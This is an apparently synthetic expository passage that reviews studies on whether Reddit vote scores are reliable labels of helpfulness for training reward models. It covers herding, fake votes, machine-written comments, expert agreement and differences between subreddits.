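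If the two rankings follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, correlations of 0.54 and 0.80 mean that the higher-scoring article in a random pair also has the higher estimated quality about 69% and 80% of the time, respectively. Between a fifth and a third of preference pairs built from these scores would therefore be in the wrong order. Pairs with a large difference in score should be in the right order more often.

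This is good evidence that exposure and herding don't overwhelm everything else, but Stoddard could study only articles that received enough attention to track. About 5,000 articles appeared on Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. On Reddit, the median article in the data had 38 votes, while many submissions receive almost none. Research surveyed by Medvedev and colleagues found that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone posted them. This kind of analysis would also miss good answers that nobody notices.

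The model also makes some doubtful assumptions, including that an article's quality is fixed and that the same kinds of people see it wherever it appears. Stoddard excluded the top few positions in each subreddit because articles there were likely to reach Reddit's front page and a different audience. In r/news and r/pics, the full model implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50, so Stoddard removed the score effect for those two subreddits.

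The study also covered links to outside articles, not comments, and excluded subreddits devoted to discussion. Most importantly, it defined quality by votes. If people reward jokes, the model will give a good joke a high quality score. Medvedev and colleagues describe another study in which jokes tended to receive higher scores than a model predicted from their text, timing and place in the thread. Removing the effects of exposure and herding would show more clearly what voters like, but not whether they like the most helpful answer.

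### Fake votes

All of this assumes that real people are voting. Companies now have an extra reason to promote themselves on Reddit because chatbots often cite it, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). In July 2026, Reddit said it was revoking close to 2 million inauthentic votes a day and catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments (Chen, 2026, *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*). Social Media Today specifies that these were votes on posts.

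The figure counts only the fake votes Reddit finds, which may be very different from the number cast. It could rise because manipulation is increasing or because detection is improving. Without the total number of votes, it is also impossible to say what share are fake. Reddit has introduced labels for permitted bots and asks suspicious accounts for verification. But it also lets users hide their posting history, and PPC Land reports that moderators have seen bot farms use this to avoid detection.

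Fake votes on posts mainly affect which threads people see, and therefore which are likely to enter a dataset. Fake votes on comments would affect the labels directly, but Reddit's figure doesn't show how common they are. Removing a fake vote may not undo all its effects. If an early downvote has already hidden a comment from most readers, deleting that vote the next day restores one point but not the upvotes those readers might have given.

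### Machine-written comments

Language models also write some of the comments in newer threads. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched for such comments in 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how closely a text's wording matches what a language model would likely write. They tested 9 million comments of at least 250 tokens and counted only those the detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written.

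Machine-written comments were rare overall, but they reached 6.3% of the long comments studied in r/askscience in July 2023 and a monthly high of 8.5% in r/teenagers. About 2% of active users produced all the machine-written text. The true share is probably higher, since lowering the detection threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimate.

Voters did not seem to penalize machine-written comments. The researchers compared scores in 102 combinations of subreddit and month that each had at least 50 machine-written and 50 human-written comments. About three quarters showed no consistent difference, and in all but one of the rest, machine-written comments scored higher. Most of these cases came from r/relationship_advice and r/teenagers, but one came from r/explainlikeimfive, which is also in SHP.

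This doesn't show that people prefer machine-written advice, because the machine-written comments were longer and the comparison did not account for topic, the author's popularity or how early a comment appeared. The r/teenagers results are especially doubtful because some date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. La Cava and colleagues found that the early comments flagged as machine-written there were repetitive and badly punctuated, and suggest that older text generators wrote them. But some may be unusual comments that teenagers wrote themselves.

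A more recent study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), compared 223,775 comments from 2021–22 and from January 2024 to November 2025. It found no sign that comments in advice communities such as r/legaladvice and r/AskDocs had become more like machine-written text relative to comments in hobby communities such as r/knitting. Posts in the advice communities had, but only by the equivalent of about 2 to 3 percentage points.

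The comparison would miss a rise that was equally large in both kinds of community. The detectors also performed poorly on comments. Ibrahim and Zaki had four language models write replies to real Reddit posts, then measured how often each detector gave a machine-written reply a more machine-like score than a human one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Fast-DetectGPT was right 79% of the time for GPT-4o but only 55% to 66% for the other three models. A second detector, Binoculars, did better, with 94% for GPT-4o and 85% for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 70% for GLM-5.2, the newest of the four. The study is therefore weak evidence that machine-written answers are rare, particularly those from recent models.

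SHP largely avoids this problem because its posts date from before 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for only a month. A dataset built from newer threads could contain many pairs in which a chatbot's answer outscored a person's. The label may still be correct if real readers found the chatbot's answer more helpful. But La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments in information-seeking subreddits expressed more praise and support, while human ones conveyed more factual knowledge and personal experience. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to favour the style of existing chatbots, and its developers might mistake this for a human preference. Using only comments from before ChatGPT's release would avoid most of this, but would leave out every question people have asked since.

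## How often do independent judges agree with the votes?

Exposure, herding and chance all distort scores. To test how often they change which of two comments scores higher, researchers can show people both comments without the votes and count how often they prefer the one with the higher score. Because people also disagree with each other, even a perfect measure of preference would match their choices well under 100% of the time.

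### How often people agree with each other

Stiennon and colleagues had more than one person compare some pairs of TL;DR summaries. Two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time. On pairs of summaries from a single small model, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures leave out pairs where someone had no preference.

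Two researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, and this rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. When three labellers judged the same pair, their most common choice matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller.

Other projects report similar figures. Xu and colleagues cite 73% agreement between the contractors who compared WebGPT's answers. In *SHARD* (2026), three crowdworkers judged which of two responses was more helpful, with ties allowed, and reached a kappa of 0.48. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. For a choice between two equally popular options, 72% agreement is a kappa of 0.44. Annotators can agree more often when their instructions are clearer, but Reddit voters have no comparable instructions. In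 *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for systems that handle both images and text, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75% after changes that included telling the expert annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions.

These figures limit how well any label can match one person's choice. Suppose that in every pair a fraction p of labellers would choose the more popular summary. Two randomly chosen labellers then agree with this probability:

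p² + (1 − p)²

If two labellers agree 72% of the time, a label that always identified the majority's choice would match a random labeller about 83% of the time, and less if some pairs are more divisive than others. A fair standard for votes is therefore about 83% when they are compared with one person, and 100% only when they are compared with the majority.

### A guessing game with images

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to compare Reddit's scores with players' own preferences. Players saw two image posts from the same subreddit, with titles but no scores. They chose the one they preferred and guessed which had received more upvotes, and then the game revealed the scores. The preferences were the data, and the guessing was included to make the game fun. In about a week in early 2017, players made 20,674 choices on 400 pairs, about 50 per pair.

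In 68.0% of pairs (±4.6 points), the majority of players preferred the higher-scoring image. The figure was nearly 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit by score and the other was in the bottom half.

Both results depend on how the researchers chose the pairs. They divided each subreddit's images into four bands by score: the top 5%, the next 20%, the next 25% and the bottom half. Every pair included at least one image from the top quarter, because early testers had complained that pairs of low-scoring images were too hard. Leaving those pairs out probably made the scores look more reliable. But most of the pairs they used had fairly similar scores, which made the test harder. Few pairs had very different scores, so the 90% figure is much less certain than the 68%, and the researchers warn that it might not hold in a larger sample.

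The majority among the players can itself be wrong. If all Reddit users would split 55 to 45 over a pair, a random sample of 50 would have the wrong majority about one time in five. The score may therefore have been right in some of the 32% of mismatches. Close splits were common in the game. Only 10% of pairs had a kappa above 0.40, which for a two-way choice means a split of roughly 82 to 18 or wider. The score matched the majority in about 60% of the pairs that divided players most and about 75% of those they agreed on most.

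Individual players' own preferences matched the scores only 54.0% of the time, even though the majority's preference matched them 68% of the time. Both can be true when players disagree with one another. Suppose players split 60 to 40 on each of ten pairs, and the higher-scoring image is the majority's favourite in seven of them. A random player then agrees with the score 60% of the time on those seven pairs and 40% on the other three, which averages 54%. Players' guesses about which image had more votes were right 60.6% of the time, so they had some sense of how Reddit's taste differed from their own.

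Stoddard's earlier study, described above, was more favourable to votes. Its correlations implied that the higher-scoring article was the better one in roughly 69% to 80% of random pairs. The game's result is close to the bottom of that range. The earlier study inferred quality from the votes themselves, while people in the game were asked directly, so the game is the stronger evidence about preference, at least for images.

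### Would the same be true of answers?

Glenski and colleagues deliberately chose eight subreddits whose subjects needed no special knowledge, including r/aww, r/funny and r/EarthPorn (landscape photographs). Players who were active in a subreddit were no better at guessing its scores than people who did not use Reddit. Active members would probably do better than outsiders in a subreddit for engineers. Judging a picture of a dog takes seconds and is a matter of taste, whereas an answer about contract law takes longer to read, and a reader may need training to see what is wrong with it.

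The images were also separate posts, which may have appeared on different days and reached very different audiences. Two comments in one thread at least share the readers who open that thread, so their scores should be easier to compare. SHP's timestamp rule also removes some pairs in which one comment scored higher because it was posted earlier. Votes on answers could therefore be a better or worse guide to preference than votes on images.

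Many of the players came from a subreddit about web games, and they judged some images years after the original vote. A mismatch could mean that exposure or herding had distorted the score, or only that gamers in 2017 liked different pictures from the people who had voted. Scores matched players' preferences better in smaller subreddits, where a post faces less competition for attention, which weakly supports the distortion explanation. But with only eight subreddits, the pattern may not be reliable.

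### How many people is a score worth?

A percentage doesn't show how informative a score is compared with asking a few people. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) propose a measure of this called rater equivalence. It is the smallest number of independent raters whose combined opinion predicts another person's judgment as well as the score does. The team, which included two of the researchers behind the game, applied the measure to the game's data.

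They first used the scores to predict a random player's choice. Their predictions were the rates at which players chose the higher-scoring image, which were 57.8% when it was on the left and 57.2% when it was on the right. These rates are slightly higher than the 54.0% in the original analysis but still close to chance. They graded each prediction with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use to train reward models. They then drew panels of one, two, three or more other players who had judged the same pair, combined their choices into a prediction and graded it the same way. The rater equivalence is the panel size at which the panel's predictions do as well as those based on the score.

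Reddit's scores were as informative as a panel of 2.39 raters, meaning three raters for 39% of the pairs and two for the rest. Asking three people which image they preferred would therefore be more informative than using the scores, even though most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

Those votes were separate reactions to separate posts. If they had all been independent comparisons of the two images, they would have identified the majority's favourite almost every time. Having many votes reduces random error in a score, but not errors that affect many votes at once, as when one image reaches far more people.

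The figure of 2.39 depends on how the panel's choices become a prediction. The simplest method uses the panel's vote shares as probabilities. If a one-person panel prefers image A, this method gives a probability close to 100% that the next person will too. Suppose that probability is 99%, but two players agree only 55% of the time. The average penalty is then about 2.08, compared with 0.69 for always guessing 50%. A better method is to measure how often a single vote for an image was followed by another vote for the same image in the rest of the data, and use that rate, 55%, as the prediction. Its average penalty is slightly below 0.69.

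| Method of combining raters | How it predicts the next choice | Raters needed to match Reddit's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | How often the same pattern of votes led to that choice in other pairs | 2.39 |
| Vote shares | The panel's own percentages | 11.41 |

The larger number favors Reddit only because it comes from comparing the scores with a panel whose answers are interpreted poorly. Resnick and colleagues prove that, with enough data and this kind of penalty, the Bayesian method gives the lowest possible rater equivalence. Someone who can ask three people and interpret their answers sensibly should therefore use 2.39. The same method gives a rater equivalence of 7.63 for a program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and 0.48 for one that judges the credibility of news events.

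These results apply to these 400 pairs. A set with larger score gaps would probably have a higher rater equivalence, just as the match with the majority was better for such pairs.

Resnick and colleagues also argue against using the majority as the standard on matters of taste. Choosing the less popular of two images disappoints about half of people when they split 51 to 49 and nearly everyone when they split 95 to 5, but a comparison with the majority counts one error in either case. The researchers recommend comparing a prediction with one person at a time and averaging the results. This suits a chatbot, which usually answers one person at a time, and by this standard Reddit's scores do worse than the 68% figure suggests.

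### Votes on advice

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on written advice in *AdvisorQA*. Their dataset has 10,350 questions about personal and everyday problems, most of them from r/LifeProTips. The questions average 8.9 answers each, which the team ranked by votes. Human judges preferred the top answer to the second-ranked one 66.7% of the time, and to the lowest-ranked one 83.3% of the time.

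These figures resemble those from the image game, including the improvement when the scores are far apart. But they equal two thirds and five sixths, fractions that often result from a small number of comparisons, so they may be imprecise. The team also used the ranking without a timestamp rule, and acknowledges that early answers have an advantage, especially further down.

The team takes the 66.7% agreement rate as a sign that votes measure helpfulness well, partly because it is close to the top answer's share of the votes. The top two answers averaged about 71 and 32 upvotes, so the top one had 69% of their combined total. The similarity between these percentages is weak support, since readers can upvote both answers or see only one. The judges' choices are better evidence, and they suggest that votes on advice carry real information about what people find helpful.

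Language models of the time had trouble detecting some of that information. GPT-4 Turbo picked the higher-ranked of the top two answers 54.0% of the time, and a small model trained on the rankings reached at most 57.5%. When these two models disagreed, the team asked annotators why the winning answer was better. Annotators mentioned empathy, practicality and creativity more often when the trained model had been right, and ethics and clarity more often when GPT-4 had been right. Voters on r/LifeProTips thus seem to judge advice somewhat differently from a general-purpose model.

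### What experts prefer

Xu and colleagues ran the closest test for factual questions. They hired experts through Upwork to judge answers to questions posted between July and December 2021 on r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians, two subreddits included in SHP. For some questions, the experts compared a highly upvoted answer with one that had fewer votes. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field, spent 15 to 30 minutes on a question and wrote a paragraph to justify the choice.

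| Field | Experts | Pairs | Preferred the higher-voted answer | Agreement between experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 5 | 80% | 0.65 |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 76.7% | 0.52 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 70% | One expert |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 60% | One expert |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Technology | 1 | 10 | 40% | One expert |

The average across the seven fields is 62.4%, but this gives the five history pairs as much weight as the ten in each other field. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers it to about 61%. With 65 pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly 12 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 73%. Experts probably prefer higher-voted answers more often than not, but 65 pairs are too few to rule out that votes predict expert preferences no better than chance.

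The differences between fields are even less reliable. The technology result comes from one expert, who preferred the higher-voted answer in four of ten pairs. Someone choosing at random would pick the higher-voted answer in four or fewer pairs about 38% of the time, so these results don't show that votes match expert preferences better in history than in technology.

The experts also disagreed with each other. Two experts in the same field chose the same answer about 80% of the time, counting comparisons that involved a model's answer. By the calculation used for the summaries, a label that always matched the experts' majority would match a single expert at most about 89% of the time. The votes matched the experts much less often. Xu and colleagues don't treat the experts' disagreements as mistakes, because the experts valued different things. One who cares most about completeness may reasonably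 reject an answer that another likes for being clear.

The researchers analysed 50 of the experts' written justifications and 50 from the WebGPT contractors, all from comparisons between a person's answer and a model's. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 and contractors in 20. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for contractors, who more often chose an answer because it was concise or specific. Both groups cared most about whether an answer was easy to follow. They judged different questions and models, which may explain part of the contrast. But contractors without special training can check a claim only against the sources they have, and most Reddit voters are presumably in a similar position or do not check at all.

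Length may also influence the experts' choices. Always picking the longer answer would have matched their choice in 68% of 129 comparisons, slightly above the 62% for votes. Those comparisons included model-written answers, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they do show that 62% is a low level of agreement. The experts preferred GPT-3's answers to highly upvoted human ones 61.8% of the time on average, although on history questions they chose the human answer about three quarters of the time. Current models are far stronger than the 2022 version of GPT-3 used in this test.

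A more conclusive study would not be especially expensive. About 1,000 pairs would reduce the margin of error to 3 points. One expert judgment per pair would cost $3,250 at the $3.25 per question that Xu and colleagues paid, although it would take the experts 250 to 500 hours in total.

### Are popular answers more accurate?

Even an expert's preference records only which answer was better, not whether it was accurate or complete. One question asked why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer, which covered hormones and sun exposure, to a Reddit answer that offered only a theory about hormones and skull growth. But the expert noted that both left out genetics, a major cause.

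Few studies have directly tested Reddit scores against factual accuracy. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what earns positive feedback on Reddit, treats a high score as a sign of community approval, not a guarantee of accuracy or quality. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* rated threads from Reddit and two other sites, Mumsnet and Patient. Reddit had the most threads with the best rating (33, compared with 9 and 12) and also the most with the worst (7, compared with 3 and 1). The quality of Reddit's health advice varies a good deal, but the ratings do not show whether voters can tell good advice from bad.

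Studies of health videos have compared popularity, measured by likes, with quality more directly. Several rate quality with DISCERN, a questionnaire for assessing health information, or a modified version of it.

| Study | Platform and subject | Correlation between likes and quality |
|---|---|---|
| *Quality, Reliability, and Viewer Engagement of YouTube Videos on Esophageal Cancer* | YouTube, cancer | 0.06, not significant |
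| *The COVID-19 and chloroquine infodemic* | YouTube, a proposed COVID-19 treatment | 0.29 |
| *The Spread of Non-Evidence-Based Health Claims on Social Media* | Instagram, taping the mouth shut | None found |

The Instagram result is weak evidence because 180 of the videos had a total quality score of zero and only four scored 3 or 4, so a link between likes and quality would be hard to detect. The two YouTube results differ, but even the more favourable one shows only a weak relationship. If likes and quality are jointly normally distributed, the video with more likes would be the better one in about 59% of random pairs. Unlike Reddit scores, likes don't subtract downvotes, and two YouTube videos are not competing answers to the same question.

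Ratings can differ from independent judgments even when people are asked explicitly about helpfulness. On the social network X, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used a system based on language models to check notes about health. Among notes that users had rated helpful, the system's assessment differed from theirs on correctness in 14.0% of cases and on relevance in 11.7%. Some of those differences could be the system's mistakes. But two human experts reviewed 89 notes that it had classified as relevant but incorrect, and found three recurring problems: claims that the cited source did not support, misreadings of the source, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. A note with a link can look well supported to someone who doesn't open the link, and the same is probably true of a Reddit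 comment.

### Majority taste, expert judgment and factual correctness

Suppose someone asks a cooking forum whether homemade garlic oil can stay in the cupboard. One commenter replies warmly that their family has kept it there for years. Another explains in two dry sentences that garlic in oil can grow the bacteria that cause botulism, so it belongs in the fridge. Most readers might prefer the first reply and a food scientist would choose the second, but whether the oil is safe doesn't depend on what any of them prefer.

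A developer who trains on votes therefore has to decide what the votes are supposed to represent. They represent majority taste moderately well. The majority chose the higher-scoring item in about two thirds of the image pairs, and much more often when the scores were far apart. For stories or jokes, taste may be all that matters, and LitBench tested votes on fiction with its own readers.

The best available estimate is that experts agree with the votes about 61% of the time, but the margin of error includes chance. Developers who want a legal or medical assistant to give answers professionals would approve of should have professionals check a sample of the vote-based labels before relying on them.

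To test factual correctness, researchers have to check the claims themselves. Resnick and colleagues show that when a question has an objectively right answer, no panel of raters, however large, is guaranteed to give a system the same grade it would get if scored against the right answers. SHP's timestamp rule and a filter for large score ratios may bring its labels closer to what most readers prefer, but neither can detect an error that most readers believe.

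## Do votes express one standard of helpfulness or many local ones?

A warm anecdote may do well in a support forum and badly in r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect sources. A developer who pools preference pairs from dozens of subreddits treats all the votes as evidence of a single standard. Whether this is reasonable depends on what voters reward and how much that varies between subreddits.

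### Finding the reasons behind the labels

A reward model can predict which comment voters will prefer without showing why. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method to look for the reasons without having to guess them in advance.

The first step is to describe how the two responses in a pair differ. An embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract one set from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few of 32 learned features, on average four per pair. A feature's value is positive when response A shows more of it and negative when B does.

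The second step names the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description of what separates the responses, such as use of slang. A smaller model then uses the description to judge 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate with the feature's actual values. For Reddit, 25 of the 32 features passed.

The last step estimates how each feature is related to the label:

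P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γd)

Here z is the value of the feature, d is the difference in length between the responses, and α is a constant. Longer comments often win, so without d the estimated effect of a feature that is common in long comments would include the effect of length. The researchers then convert β into a change in win rate. They describe this change as the gap between pairs where A shows more of the feature and pairs where B does, but their formula gives the change from a neutral pair, which is about half as large. An effect of 10 points could therefore mean a rise from 45% to 55% or from 50% to 60%.

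### What wins on Reddit

The Reddit data came from SHP-2, the larger successor to SHP. Movva and colleagues kept pairs in which the winner had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser, and took no more than 1,000 pairs from any subreddit. They also tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so the results mostly concern advice and opinion.

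| Feature of the comment | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Concise, direct advice without extra elaboration | +31 | 19% |
| Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| General advice, not personal anecdotes | +7 | 23% |
| Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
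| Joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 | 11% |
| Detailed explanation in several sentences | −10 | 30% |
| Brief reply without substance | −12 | 8% |

Only 12 of the 25 features had a statistically significant relationship with the label. These are probably the 12 features with effects of at least 6 points in either direction, so the 3-point advantage for jokes may be due to chance.

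The results on anecdotes conflict. Comments that offer anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance do better, but so do comments that give general advice instead of anecdotes. Long explanations gain 29 points under one description and lose 10 under another. This is partly because a description of a few words can't fully capture what a feature responds to. Across the seven datasets in the study, the average correlation between a feature's values and judgments based on its description was only 0.33. We can fairly safely conclude that Reddit voters like direct answers and don't mind slang, but it is much less certain whether they prefer personal stories to practical advice.

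These are also correlations. Someone who writes informally may be a regular who knows what the forum's members like, in which case adding slang to a newcomer's answer would not get it more votes. A reward model could still learn to score slang higher, because it learns from whatever predicts the label.

### Labellers who dislike jokes

Movva and colleagues also compared Reddit with datasets in which people had judged chatbots' responses. They had a language model check 10,000 random pairs from each dataset for the same 12 features, then estimated the effects as before. In this analysis, flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, but lowered it in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, the largest effect was that informal language lowered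 the win rate. Reddit voters also favoured comments that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, while the people who labelled another dataset, Community Alignment, disfavoured responses that did so.

Reddit users may have favoured jokes more than hired labellers did because the two groups judged different jokes. The Reddit jokes came from people who knew the forum and may have been replying to light-hearted questions, while the jokes in HH-RLHF came from a language model whose user may have wanted a serious answer. To separate the judges' tastes from the quality of the jokes, researchers would have to show labellers the same Reddit comments.

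The conflict still matters to anyone who combines the datasets. Stanford, for example, trained its SteamSHP models on both SHP and HH-RLHF. If jokes tend to win in one dataset and lose in the other, a reward model may learn a weak average of the two preferences, or it may learn to distinguish the two kinds of conversation and score jokes differently in each. Movva and colleagues warn that standard RLHF has no explicit way to represent such disagreements.

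One remedy is to correct the data one feature at a time. On LMArena, voters often preferred an answer that fulfilled a harmful request to one that refused. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, which raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) without harming its other abilities. A developer could likewise reverse the labels on Reddit pairs where voters preferred a joke to a serious answer to a practical question, although the researchers tested this method only on LMArena.

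### An audit that points the other way

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) report nearly the opposite about Reddit votes. They mainly study Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that summarises Reddit discussions. They wrote 10,000 questions based on real posts in 20 advice and support subreddits and submitted each one to the tool three times. They then collected the full threads the tool had used, which contained 14.68 million comments.

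Most of the audit concerns which comments the tool selects, but the researchers also tested whether voters favoured the same kinds of language. They ranked the comments in each thread by score and tested how ten linguistic features related to that ranking. Formal comments tended to score higher, while comments with positive emotion or what the researchers call experiential voice tended to score lower. They measured experiential voice by counting words such as "I", past-tense verbs, and words about feeling and perception. Comments with toxic language or negative emotion tended to score higher, but only very slightly.

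| | Movva and colleagues | Goyal and colleagues' audit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the comments | SHP-2, with at most 1,000 pairs per subreddit | Threads that Reddit Answers retrieved for advice questions |
| Type of comment | Top-level comments only | Top-level comments and replies at any depth |
| Unit of analysis | A pair with a score ratio of at least 2 | A comment's place in its thread |
| Measure of style | Learned features with written descriptions | Word counts and automatic classifiers |
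| Comment length | Held constant | No stated control in the voting analysis |
| Posting time | The winner is never the earlier comment | No stated control in the voting analysis |

Including replies could by itself produce opposite results. Suppose a thread has four top-level answers and six replies. The two informal answers score highest, the two formal answers come third and fourth, and the six replies, all informal, come fifth to tenth. Among the top-level answers, both informal ones rank above both formal ones. Across the whole thread, however, the formal comments have an average rank of 3.5 and the informal ones 6, so voters appear to favour formality.

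This probably explains part of the difference. Only 53% of the comments in the audit were top-level, and replies are often short and conversational. When Goyal and colleagues repeated their analysis of the search tool's selections with only top-level comments, the preference for formality and the bias against experiential voice both weakened but did not disappear. They describe no such check for votes.

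Posting time could also make the two results differ. In SHP-2, the timestamp rule means the preferred comment in each pair is the later one, whereas early comments have an advantage in a full thread. If people tend to post quick practical advice first and personal stories later, stories will look popular in SHP-2 and unpopular in the audit, even if voters like both equally.

The two studies also measure style differently. A lawyer's comment that says "I saw this clause fail in court last year, so take it out" gives actionable guidance but would score highly for experiential voice. The comment "Everyone goes through this, and it gets better" offers only encouragement but contains neither "I" nor the past tense. The studies could therefore classify each comment differently.

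The published results can't fully resolve the conflict. A direct test would apply both measures of style to the same top-level comments, holding length and posting time constant. Until someone does this, Movva and colleagues' results are the better guide to what a reward model would learn from SHP-style pairs, because they come from such pairs. The audit is a reason not to assume those results describe what Reddit users like in general.

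### Can a model recognise what a subreddit values?

Both studies look for preferences across many subreddits at once. Other researchers have tried to identify local ones. VALUESCOPE trained a separate model for each of 13 subreddits, and *PrefPalette* (2025) breaks preferences down into separate attributes. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that used a language model to find the values expressed in highly upvoted comments. That study found some values common across Reddit, some shared by groups of subreddits and some specific to a single subreddit.

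Their own study tests whether models can recognise what a particular subreddit approves of. It uses 75,000 comments posted between May 2016 and February 2017 in 15 subreddits, including r/science, r/legaladvice, r/DIY and r/socialism. Half have scores in the top 5% for their subreddit, and the other half fall below the 70th percentile. A model has to tell which group a comment belongs to. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one, which is 0.50 for guessing.

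The researchers trained each of four types of classifier both on all 15 subreddits together (the pooled version) and on individual subreddits (the local versions).

| Classifier | One pooled model | Average of 15 local models |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The local models did slightly better despite having a fifteenth of the training data, which suggests that subreddits differ in what they reward. The researchers also report that qualities associated with approval in one type of community often count against a comment in another. But the pooled models came close, especially the more capable ones. With ModernBERT, the gap was 0.01, compared with a standard deviation of 0.04 in the local models' results across subreddits.

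DialogRPT, which Gao and colleagues trained in 2020 to predict Reddit scores in general, reached only 0.59. Rating the least toxic comments highest did worse than guessing, at 0.45, so politeness is a poor guide to what a community likes.

General-purpose chatbots also did badly when the researchers asked them directly for a prediction. GPT-4o scored 0.58 from the comment alone and 0.62 when also given the parent comment and a description of the subreddit. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.53 from the comment alone. With basic prompts, the chatbots rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued, often missing inside references, casual humour and direct personal experience. So at least some highly upvoted comments rely on the informality and personal stories that the Reddit Answers audit found voters disfavour on average.

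The test probably makes the chatbots look worse than they were. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% by upvotes, but half of the test comments were in that group. A chatbot that took the question literally would reasonably say no most of the time. The chatbots also answered only yes or no, and with such answers AUROC is the average of the accuracy on the top comments and the accuracy on the rest. A model that says yes to 20% of the top comments and 4% of the others would score 0.58, no matter how well it could have ranked them if asked for probabilities.

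A fairer comparison is with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that also gave only labels. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.65 with the comment alone and 0.71 with the extra context, so examples of a community's votes clearly helped. All of these models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well newer models would do.

No model could have scored close to 1, since the comments came from different threads. A comment in a very popular thread can reach the top 5% mainly because many people saw it, which can't be determined from its text. Goyal and colleagues also tested whether context helped a Gemma model that had already learned from Reddit's votes. Naming the comment's subreddit raised the model's score by only 0.01, while adding the comment being replied to raised it by another 0.05.

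### Telling the model who is voting

Another way to handle local standards is to train one model on all the votes and identify the subreddit each vote came from. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) does this by putting the subreddit's name before the question in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The model then learns to answer for a particular community. It could learn, for example, to answer the same question about immigration differently for r/Conservative and r/askliberal.

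Kumar and colleagues' dataset contains about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. They chose forums with similar subjects but different values or rules, whereas SHP's forums were chosen because people there value helpful answers. One group includes r/AskHistorians and r/History, which allows less academic answers. They used SHP's timestamp rule, required a score ratio of at least 2 and took at most five pairs from each thread. They also dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other.

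Before training the chatbot, the researchers tested whether the subreddit's name helped a reward model predict votes. They trained two versions of Llama 2 7B with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, one with the name and one without it.

| Subject | Subreddits | Training pairs | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 71 | 160,854 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
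| History | 5 | 28,645 | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The name helped in every group, by at most 1.2 points. The gains for politics and gender fit the idea that these communities differ in their values, while science forums may differ mainly in subject. The history result is less reliable because its test set has only 591 questions.

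The subreddit's name made more difference to what the chatbot wrote. Kumar and colleagues report that human annotators preferred the answers of models that had the name, that these answers also scored better on automatic measures, and that giving a model a random subreddit's name made its answers considerably worse. This shows that the models used the name, but not necessarily to apply a different standard of helpfulness, because a wrong name could also mislead a model about the subject of the question.

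### Should the votes be pooled?

The case for pooling votes from many subreddits is that local quirks can cancel out. Users of one subreddit may upvote a running joke that means nothing elsewhere, while users of another may downvote any mention of a particular brand. If such tastes differ between subreddits, a model trained on the pooled votes will learn little from them and more from what the communities have in common.

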